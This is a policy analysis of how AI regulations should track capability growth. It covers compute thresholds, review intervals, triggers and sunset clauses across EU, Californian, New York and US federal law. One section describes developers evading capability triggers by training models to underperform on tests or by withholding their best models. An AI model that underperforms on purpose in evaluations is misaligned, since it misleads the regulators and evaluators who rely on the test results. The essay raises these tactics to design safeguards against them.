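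California and New York set tighter deadlines for companies than for themselves, and neither state faces a penalty if it never revises its definition of a frontier model. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. They have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In New York, they must also renew a disclosure statement every two years, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they let it lapse.

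The revenue test also has gaps. A company that had revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, because the test uses only the previous calendar year's revenue. A well-funded laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells nothing would not count as large unless its affiliates had enough revenue.

### The federal bill

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members introduced on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes a single national standard to replace differing state rules, and tiered requirements that increase with developer size. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll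 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this power "narrow" and lists three sets of rules with 180-day deadlines, including the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. These deadlines would get the first rules written quickly, but they don't set a schedule for revising them.

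The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test doesn't need updating when compute grows fivefold, but someone has to estimate the expected benefits and catastrophic risk of each model.

Lawmakers have mostly justified these rules by saying that AI is moving fast, without saying how fast. SB 53 describes the frontier as "rapidly evolving", and Obernolte introduced his bill by saying AI is "advancing rapidly". Neither California's law nor New York's mentions a doubling time. METR's chart has influenced politics more directly outside legislation. For example, it helped prompt Senator Sanders's call for a slowdown. A doubling time written into a statute could soon be outdated, since METR's headline figure has nearly halved since March 2025.

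The table compares the provisions.

| Provision | What it measures | Who can change it | How often | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^25 training operations | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | "When necessary" | Threshold stays |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Type of use | Parliament and Council | Commission assesses every year | List stays |
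| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Type of use | Commission, within existing areas | Commission assesses every year | List stays |
| EU code of practice | Company's own risk levels | Companies that sign | Framework every 12 months, top models' reports every 6 | Company breaks a voluntary commitment |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, $500 million revenue | Legislature, on advice | Advice every year from January 2027 | Definitions stay |
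| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, $500 million revenue | Legislature, on advice | Advice every year from January 2028 | Definitions stay |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Size of developer, in tiers | Under Secretary writes detailed rules | First rules within 180 days | Not yet law |

### How a fixed compute threshold ages

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that there will be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above California's threshold of 10^26.

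The count rises faster each year even if the number of models that companies release stays the same. Suppose developers release 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, 15 more within the next factor of ten below that, and so on. If compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run rises by 0.7 of a factor of ten each year. After t years, the number of new models above a fixed threshold is then 15 × 0.7t, or 10.5t a year, and the total is

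N = 5.25 · t²

Counting from March 2023, this gives about 27 models by June 2025, close to Epoch AI's count, and about 170 by the end of 2028, inside the forecast range. The threshold captures more new models each year, although the number closest to the frontier stays at 15. Kumar and Manning estimate that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would capture a steady 14 to 16 a year.

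Crossing the threshold also gets cheaper. Chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so a training run that cost €50 million in 2024 would cost about €7 million in 2029. If the threshold hasn't been updated by then, a rule designed for a handful of very large companies could apply to many smaller ones. Each could contest the presumption, but the Commission would have to examine every case individually.

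Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule C = 6ND puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. V3 nevertheless outperformed the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks, and DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on it with relatively little extra training. The same rule gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025.

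To keep singling out the most advanced models, lawmakers have to raise the threshold as compute grows, but to keep covering every model with a given dangerous ability, they have to lower it as efficiency improves. The table starts from 10^25 in August 2024 and assumes that compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year.

| Date | What is due | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows a fixed ability |
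|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| January 2027 | California's first recommendations | 5 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^23 |
| August 2028 | First four-yearly EU evaluation | 6 × 10^27 | 1 × 10^23 |
| August 2029 | First EU review of the whole Act | 3 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^22 |

By August 2029, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 760,000. Faster efficiency gains would widen the gap, and slower growth in compute would narrow it. Either way, no single number could serve both purposes for long, so somebody has to choose between the purposes before the threshold can be kept up to date.

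California's SB 53 is explicitly meant to cover the most advanced models as AI improves, while sparing smaller companies. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, in which case "additional legislation may be needed". The EU's stated aim is similar, but Article 51 of its AI Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Those improvements favour lowering the threshold, since they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, so it can regulate an efficient and dangerous model without bringing in every other model trained with the same amount of compute.

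### Why lawmakers still start with compute

Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should look for a definition that lets developers work out as early as possible, ideally before training, whether it covers them. The definition should be simple to apply, and people outside the company should be able to verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two. A company has to plan its chips and budget before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use. It can't know the model's benchmark scores or time horizon until at least part of the training is done. By then, it may already have a model that somebody could steal or that staff have started to use. Compute also has a true zero and a fixed unit, whereas a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change after its release, and METR's horizons depend on its choice of tasks. A company accused of breaking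 the law could reasonably object to a threshold of 170 index points if a recalculation had moved its model from 169 to 171.

Compute is weaker on outside verification because outsiders usually have to estimate it. An estimate that is off by a factor of two doesn't matter for a model at 10^27 operations, but it can determine whether a model near 10^26 is covered.

The effect of a training threshold also depends on which compute it counts. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, which addresses the objection that companies now get much of their progress from later training. Neither law mentions the compute used to train a larger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation. No training threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions.

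These weaknesses are a stronger objection to using compute as the only test of danger than to using it as a first filter, where compute is used to choose which developers' models get a closer look and evaluations of those models determine what follows. The EU's rebuttable presumption works this way. However, a compute filter needs another way to include the efficient models it misses, and someone has to raise the threshold if it catches too many. California and New York would need new laws to make either change.

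### What the EU's first yearly review found

The EU has already carried out one of its yearly reviews of banned practices and high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* appeared on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the AI Act entered into force. Officials had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and studied 3,791 reported AI incidents, the latest from 31 May 2025. METR's longest published time horizon was then under two hours, but shortly before the report appeared, METR warned that its tasks could no longer measure the best models reliably.

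Task length is a poor guide to many of the harms in the report, such as deepfakes, so the evidence was still useful despite the delay. Officials found that the Act did not ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In the July amendments, Parliament and the Council added a ban that starts on 2 December 2026. The delay matters more in fields where AI was improving quickly. One government suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk sufficiently and put the idea on a monitoring list. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of eight months, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete would have grown about 2.8-fold in the 12 months between the consultation and the report.

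Most governments saw no need to change either list, mainly because the rules were too new. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk rules hadn't started. That is a sensible reason to wait before judging whether the rules work. But officials can study whether AI has changed since lawmakers wrote the rules without waiting for them to take effect, so newness is a weaker reason to put that off. If a review waits for enforcement experience, delays in enforcement will also delay the review.

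### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The July amendments delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules because preparations were behind schedule, including technical standards to help companies comply, official guidance, and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. They concluded that starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much. Neither reason concerned AI's capabilities. Over the 16 months of the longer delay, METR's time horizon would grow about 5-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 22-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

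The Commission had proposed that duties for listed uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but standards may not be ready in time, which is why the original date failed.

The amendments did not change the review dates in Article 112. The Commission still has to report by 2 August 2028 on how well the supervision system works. The rules for listed high-risk uses will have applied for eight months by then, and the rules for AI in regulated products will start that day.

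## How often should a rule be reviewed when the doubling time is uncertain?

Existing laws on frontier models schedule reviews every year, every four years or "when necessary", with no explanation of how the interval relates to the pace of AI progress. A suitable interval depends on how much AI can change before the rule stops working and on how long a revision takes.

### The longest interval that works

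The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or published study. Suppose a rule still fits after k doublings of the quantity it has to keep up with, and that quantity doubles every d months. The response lag, L, is the time from a change in capability to a revised rule in force, including measurement, decision and implementation. The interval R between reviews must then satisfy

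R ≤ k · d − L

For example, if a rule is based on January measurements, the next review starts R months later and the revised rule takes effect L months after that. The January rule therefore has to last R + L months, and it stops fitting after k · d months.

With k = 3, the rule still works when the quantity is eight times as large. The table applies k = 3 to METR's latest doubling time, a value close to its first one, and the doubling time of the slowest of the nine benchmarks in its cross-domain study.

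| Doubling time | Longest interval, 6-month lag | Longest interval, 12-month lag | Longest interval, 24-month lag | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4.8 months | None (−1.2) | None (−13.2) | About 100× |
| 7 months | 15 months | 9 months | None (−3) | 11× |
| 17 months | 45 months | 39 months | 27 months | 2.7× |

If AI capability outgrows a rule in less time than officials need to revise it, each new version will already be out of date on the day it takes effect, however often they start a review. They would have to work faster or write a rule that tolerates more growth.

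Lags of a year or more are common. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect 18 months after the last incident in the evidence for its yearly review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

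Yearly reviews don't remove this lag. A definition that California's Department of Technology recommends in January 2027 would normally be in force throughout 2028, so it has to remain suitable for two years. Training compute would grow 25-fold in that time at its current rate.

Because the lag stays the same, an error in the doubling time causes a larger percentage error in the review interval. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 by 18% from the previous version. With k = 3 and a six-month lag, this revision shortens the longest review interval by about 40%, from 4.7 months to 2.8.

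Planning for an average doubling time is also risky. The three doubling times in the table average 9.2 months, which would allow 21.6 months between reviews with a six-month lag. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, AI capability will have grown about 200-fold by the time the first revision takes effect, leaving people with an obsolete rule. If officials plan for 3.6 months and the true doubling time is 17 months, they will waste work by revising the rule after growth of only about 1.6-fold.

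### Choosing k and the measure

The value of k, the number of doublings for which a rule still fits, comes from a judgment about harm, not from the trend. With the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks and a lag of six months, a rule that fits for three doublings needs a review every 18 months, while one that fits for only one doubling needs a review every two months. Two officials who accept the same data could therefore disagree about the interval by more than a year.

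Policymakers who disagree about the doubling time can ask what people could do with AI that handles tasks two, four or eight times as long as it can now, and whether the rule would still prevent the harm it targets. A duty to report serious incidents might need little change after ten doublings, but a rule that names a particular test may stop working once most models pass it.

Equal numbers of doublings don't always mean equal changes in ability. Nguyen and Fithian identified a flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, where a model's time horizon could double three times without the model becoming much more able.

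The measure should also match the risk. For a rule on hacking, the length of cyber tasks is more relevant than the length of software tasks. If the best measure has no doubling time, officials can do the same calculation in that measure's units. Suppose a rule remains suitable until the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points. If the score rises by 14 points a year and the lag is six months, officials should start the next review after six months.

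The estimated doubling time also depends on the period used to measure it. To model AI's effect on research, Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time since 2023 instead of the longer one since 2019, because it better reflects the years in which researchers have used frontier AI. A rule about AI research could reasonably use the same period, but a trend is easier to misjudge over a short period.

### The costs of reviewing too late and too often

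Trans fats show how much harm a late review can do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified them as generally safe in 1976, and in 1993 *The Lancet* published evidence from a large study of nurses that they contribute to heart disease. The FDA did not introduce labels until 2003 or move to ban trans fats until 2013. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016), a presentation on adaptive regulation, estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year.

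But frequent reviews also cause problems. With a review every 4.8 months and a six-month lag, officials would have to start each review before the previous revision took effect. Companies would face a new version of the rule about every five months, which is less time than many would need to plan and train a frontier model. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) also describe a fairness problem, since an agency would be forcing companies to comply with a rule that it might soon soften or remove. Officials told them that budgets for writing new rules were already stretched and that re-examining old ones was unaffordable.

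Companies may prefer a bad rule to a changing one because a stable rule lets them plan. Oye says companies also fear that changes will only make rules stricter, while regulators worry that admitting uncertainty will encourage demands for deregulation. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* recommends that reviews of existing rules consider both the costs and the benefits of regulatory change.

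AI regulators also need enough skilled staff to carry out the reviews. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that limited monitoring weakens the parts of the EU's AI Act that depend on up-to-date technical judgment, and that more detailed rules alone can't fix this. Even a company with plenty of experts can test too often, as Anthropic found before it lengthened its testing interval.

A simple model shows how to balance these costs. Suppose each review costs c, and the monthly harm from an outdated rule rises by h for every month since the last review. Averaged over an interval of R months, the cost per month is

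c/R + h · R/2

which is lowest when R = √(2c/h). If h is inversely proportional to the doubling time, the best interval grows with the square root of the doubling time. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 then shortens the best interval by only 28%. The response lag adds h · L to the monthly cost whatever the interval, so officials can reduce that part only by responding faster.

This model suits harms that grow gradually, such as fraud. If crossing some level of capability could cause a catastrophe, the stricter limit of k · d − L is the better guide, because savings on earlier reviews would not make up for missing the deadline.

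### What other fields have learned

McCray and colleagues use "planned adaptation" for a rule whose makers commit in advance to reviewing it afresh and gathering new evidence for the review. They examined 32 US initiatives for revising rules and found only five that met this definition. Among the others, some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence on their effects, and some collected evidence but didn't change any rules.

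The best-developed example is the regulation of air pollution. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality standards for common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists first summarise all the evidence on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the standard only after that check. Separating these steps makes it harder for officials to adjust the evidence to suit a decision they have already made.

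The reviews changed both what the EPA regulated and how strictly. Early rules on airborne particles covered everything from soot to coarse dust. When studies found that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA set a standard for particles under 10 micrometres and later added one for those under 2.5. It loosened some standards for other pollutants. Congress paid for ten years of research timed to inform the coming reviews.

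The benefits seem to have been very large. By one set of estimates, Clean Air Act rules produced about three quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and 90% of that, or about two thirds of the total, came from controlling particles. McCray and colleagues stress that these estimates are very uncertain. The estimates also don't show how much of the benefit came from the reviews, since the EPA might have learned about small particles anyway. But without the reviews, it would have had less reason to fund the research or act on it.

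Even this programme missed its five-year deadlines, and the EPA began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. Most review promises are weaker. McCray and colleagues found six policies that promised reviews every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that agencies had carried out any of the reviews. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, note that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They attribute the slow progress partly to assigning reviews to institutions that don't suit the reviews' goals. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, found that three decades of growing information had only a limited effect on environmental policy.

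AI regulators could copy the design of the air-quality programme but not its timetable. McCray and colleagues suggest that air-pollution reviews might be adequate even if they were more than five years apart. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years.

### Dates and triggers

A fixed review date is easy to plan for and hard to dispute. It also gives researchers and funders a reason to have results ready, as happened with rules on airborne particles. But the review comes no sooner if AI progress speeds up.

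A trigger is a measured event that starts a review or a duty, in place of a set date. If progress speeds up, the trigger comes sooner. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for scoring national policies, gives its highest mark for review to countries whose process includes triggers based on specific technological advances. Triggers may also help politically. Oye observes that voters tend to see shifting targets as indecision, and that reform needs a clearly defined event to prompt it.

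A trigger must go off early enough for the revised rule to take effect by the time the old one stops fitting. Allowing for the response lag, that means after no more than k − L/d doublings. With k = 3, a six-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the limit is 1.33 doublings, or about 2.5-fold growth. The table compares reviewing every 12 months, reviewing after 2.5-fold growth, and reviewing at whichever comes first. Each cell shows when the first review starts and, in brackets, how much AI has grown when the revised rule takes effect six months later.

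| Doubling time | Date only | Trigger only | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months (32×) | 4.8 months (8×) | 4.8 months (8×) |
| 7 months | 12 months (5.9×) | 9.3 months (4.6×) | 9.3 months (4.6×) |
| 17 months | 12 months (2.1×) | 22.7 months (3.2×) | 12 months (2.1×) |

Using both the trigger and the date keeps growth within the eightfold limit in all three cases. The trigger alone does too, but only if somebody measures the growth promptly and correctly. The date is there mainly in case they don't. It also ensures that someone looks for changes the trigger doesn't measure, such as a new way of misusing an old model.

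A rule should be reviewed at regular intervals, not on a date set by a forecast of when AI will reach a particular level, because such forecasts can fail quickly. For example, *Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, forecast the time horizon on tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A review scheduled for 2028 based on that forecast would have come about two years late.

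### Who decides that a trigger has gone off?

Many existing triggers leave the decision to the company. The EU's code of practice ties new assessments to changes such as giving a model more tools or more computing power for its answers, but the company judges whether those changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model is safe (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). California and New York ask large developers to write their own criteria for when a change to a model is large enough to require disclosure.

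Models that companies use internally and change continuously are a particular problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company considered each adjustment immaterial. Ten successive improvements of 7% almost double capability. The obvious remedy is to compare the model with the last assessed version rather than the previous day's.

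An outside evaluator has less incentive to overlook a change, but it needs money, access and staff. METR would be a natural choice to measure time horizons, but each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and METR already skips some models. If a law relied on METR without funding it, the law's trigger might not go off because METR was busy.

Government agencies can have a conflict of interest too. While Japan tested every cow for mad cow disease, the United States tested about 0.05% of its cattle. US officials turned down extra tests that government scientists had recommended for a suspect animal, partly because they thought more testing would undermine confidence in their methods. When those tests were eventually run, several came back positive. According to Oye's figures, Japan had found 20 cases and the United States 2.

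Commercial aviation has a better arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over DC-10 cargo doors that had failed in flight. The board has teams ready to go to any civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It has made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80% of them. The accidents that trigger its investigations are hard to hide, whereas an AI company can keep an increase in a model's capabilities to itself.

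### Gaming, saturated tests and noise

A company that wants to stay below a trigger can limit the time or tools a model gets in a test, train the model to do badly on it, or keep its best model in-house and submit a weaker one. If a high score brings prestige as well as duties, the company may instead train for the test, and the trigger may go off when the model's abilities have changed little. Secret tasks, unannounced tests and measuring the same ability in several ways all make it harder to lower or inflate scores.

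Saturation is harder to fix because it can happen without anyone cheating. On its earlier suite, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a trigger set at 24 hours might never have gone off, however capable the models became. A better rule would also start a review when a test can no longer show that the best models are below the threshold. That wouldn't prove the models had crossed it, but it would keep people from mistaking the test's failure for evidence of safety.

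Measurement error matters most when a model's estimated time horizon is close to the rule's trigger. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". If the trigger were 10 hours, the model would exceed it on the central estimate but not on the lower bound of 5.3 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon takes about 13 months to grow from the lower bound to the upper bound of 66 hours, so the choice of bound could change the date the rule takes effect by more than a year.

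How much evidence a trigger should require depends on what it starts. A review requires few resources and commits nobody to a conclusion, so the upper bound can be enough to start one. A duty that stops a company from releasing a model should require stronger evidence, except where the harm could be irreversible.

The rule should also specify what happens if an estimate is revised. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size could move a model's measured horizon from 11 hours to 8.8, below a 10-hour threshold, without any change in the model. This hardly matters if the threshold only triggers a review, since officials can finish the review and decide to change nothing. But a company that had already restricted a product would want to know whether it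 could lift the restriction.

### Waiting until AI can help companies comply

Triggers can also depend on the cost of following a rule. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when AI can do much of the work of complying with it. They expect AI to take over tasks such as testing models, watching for security incidents and filing reports. Faster progress in AI would then bring new rules into force sooner and make them cheaper to follow.

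O'Keefe and Frazier's example is a law against exporting, without permission, a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking a model for this currently takes human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated checking system existed. The system would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every company the law covers. All these numbers are placeholders.

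The proposal could win support from people who disagree about whether regulation is coming too early or too late. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are usually on opposite sides of that debate. Existing thresholds try to limit the rules to companies that can afford them, while this trigger would limit the cost for every company. Anyone who builds good compliance tools could also expect a market for them.

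O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the obvious danger that AI may become able to help make a pathogen before it can check other models for that ability. They also admit that it would be hard to measure how much money AI saves on compliance, and even harder to predict whether every company would save as much. AI can't reduce some compliance burdens at all, such as a legally required six-month wait before a developer can release a model.

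The accuracy requirement could by itself cause a long delay. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, it would have to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. That many may never exist, and creating them for the test would be unwise. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then there would be less assurance that the system meets the 1% limit. Setting a date for the law to start regardless would remove the risk of an indefinite delay, but companies would lose the guarantee of low costs.

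### A pause that leaves less time to respond

Even if AI stopped improving, growth in computing power could make a fixed response time inadequate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement in which two rival countries, one six months behind the other, pause work on more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

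A country that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. It needs 8.61 months if it starts 12 months into the pause and 5.74 months if it starts 24 months in, although the gap between the two countries' frozen models hasn't changed. Discovering a violation within ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

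Gan also calculates how much monitoring the agreement needs. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. If inspectors would discover a violation at an average rate of m per month and the other country has w months to respond, a cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 · e^(−mw)

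which requires mw to be at least 0.383. The shorter the response time, the more monitoring the countries need. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring costs 27 · m, so neither will pay for m above 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a response time of at least 6.9 months, and it can be sustained until month 18.9. Even this amount of monitoring only makes cheating unattractive. A country that cheated anyway would escape in 68% of cases.

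The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration rather than estimated, and on a six-month gap and initial 12 months taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the two countries have equal compute but keep the six-month gap, cooperation can never begin. The main example also uses milder risks of catastrophe than the scenario it draws on. With the scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

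The length of a real agreement should therefore not be based on the 18.9-month figure. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, since it held in every variant that started with any time to respond. However, Gan assumes that compute keeps growing. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow or stop the decline in response time. Without such a limit, the parties should require faster detection as the pause goes on, or agree in advance to restart earlier.

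### Rules that do not need a forecast

All these calculations need an estimate of the pace, but some critics think policy should depend on that estimate as little as possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it. They recommend policies that would be useful under many views of the future, above all policies that build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm whenever it comes. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters and secure accounts than on preventing every model from writing them.

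In the earlier formula, these rules have a very large k. A duty to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and an independent accident investigator would be worth having at any of the three doubling times. Legislators who can't agree on a forecast can still agree on them. They also produce the evidence that later reviews need, and they remain useful if a trigger fails or a threshold is wrong.

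Still, resilience takes time to build, and policymakers need some forecast to decide when to start and what to do first. If hospitals need two years to replace insecure software, the length of tasks that attackers' AI can complete could grow anywhere from 2.7-fold to 100-fold in that time. Some groups may also adopt AI quickly, since attackers don't need a procurement process and AI companies can use their own models for research before anyone else can. And a society may not recover from an engineered pandemic in the way that it can learn from many small frauds.

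The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Resilience measures don't determine which companies must test their models before release, so a law that requires such tests still needs a threshold, and the threshold needs reviews. But legislators can set few such thresholds and let a regulator change them quickly. In the formula, cutting the lag from 12 months to 6 lengthens the allowable interval between reviews by six months at any doubling time, so this step doesn't require predicting the pace of AI.

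## When should a rule on AI expire by default?

If a scheduled review produces no decision, the rule stays in force. Under a sunset clause, the rule instead ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that this default is the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one, since legislators can extend the first and repeal the second. The default matters a great deal in practice because passing any law takes so much effort that legislatures often do nothing.

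### Why a short doubling time doesn't settle the question

Fast growth in AI capability can make a rule either obsolete or more necessary, so it isn't enough reason for every rule on AI to expire quickly. As an example of an obsolete rule, Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* cites the US requirement that truck drivers who stop at the roadside put out warning triangles, which makes little sense for a truck with no driver. A duty to protect frontier models from theft, however, becomes more important as capability grows, because a thief gains far more from a model that can do a month's work than from one that can do an hour's.

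A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows what the choice of default depends on. Let p be the probability that a rule is still worth having on its end date. If a useful rule lapses, society loses A, and if an obsolete rule stays, society loses B. The legislature corrects a wrong default with probability s if the rule has a sunset clause and r if it doesn't. The sunset then has the lower expected cost if

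(1 − s) · p · A < (1 − r) · (1 − p) · B

The doubling time doesn't appear in the formula, but it can raise or lower each of p, A and B.

Whether a sunset is better depends largely on whether an expiry date makes legislators act. Suppose losing a useful rule does four times as much harm as keeping an obsolete one. If the legislature is equally likely to act with or without a sunset, the sunset is better only when p, the chance that the rule is still useful, is below 20%. If the sunset raises the chance of action from 20% to 80%, it is better whenever p is below 50%.

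Very short sunsets are also impractical. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the earlier calculation allowed 4.8 months between reviews. If a law expired that quickly, the legislature would have to pass it again two or three times a year.

### The case for expiry

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that "a sunset clause flips the burden of proof." Supporters of a temporary law have to show that it deserves renewal, whereas a permanent law stays in force unless opponents persuade the legislature to repeal it. Dickinson and Frazier want legislators to find out whether duties such as audits and documentation reduce risk, and they worry that statutes are "sticky", because companies reorganise around them and some people then have an interest in keeping them. Compute thresholds are one of their examples of rules that soon cover many more models than legislators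 intended.

A statute can stay in force long after it becomes outdated. When US regulators first tried to make rules for an open internet, they relied on a 1934 communications law that Congress had last substantially revised in 1996, before Google or Wi-Fi networks existed, according to the Cato Institute's *Nondelegation Delegators*. The legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker propose making such laws temporary so that Congress has to revisit them regularly (The Regulatory Review, *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*).

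Gersen thinks temporary laws particularly suit newly recognised risks. Legislators know least about a risk when they first respond to it, and public fear may also be greatest then. A temporary law lets them act immediately and make a long-term commitment later, with better evidence.

Renewal may also encourage companies to be honest, because a lobbyist who misleads legislators about a temporary law will have to face them again when it expires. If the law is permanent, the lobbyist may never need their trust again. This could be a large advantage in AI, where companies hold most of the evidence about their own models. However, a company that wants a rule to lapse has a reason to withhold evidence that the rule works.

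In *The Innovation State*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) recommends sunsets for rules on fast-changing innovations. She also proposes experimental regulations, which officials try out and evaluate before deciding on a lasting rule. She limits her argument to doubts about which rules are best, and excludes doubts about risks to public health or safety. An experiment is reasonable when experts agree, for example, that an AI system could discriminate against job applicants and disagree only about the remedy. But experts often disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, and a failed experiment with them could do much more harm.

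### The case against expiry

A useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to whether it works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It expired at the end of September 2025 as the US government shut down, and Congress restored it about six weeks later with a short extension. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that a long-term renewal was still stuck, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. An AI safety rule could lapse the same way while legislators argued about something else.

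Companies may also do the minimum and hope that a rule lapses. If a rule lasts two years and requires a security system that takes 18 months to build, a company would have to use the system for only six months.

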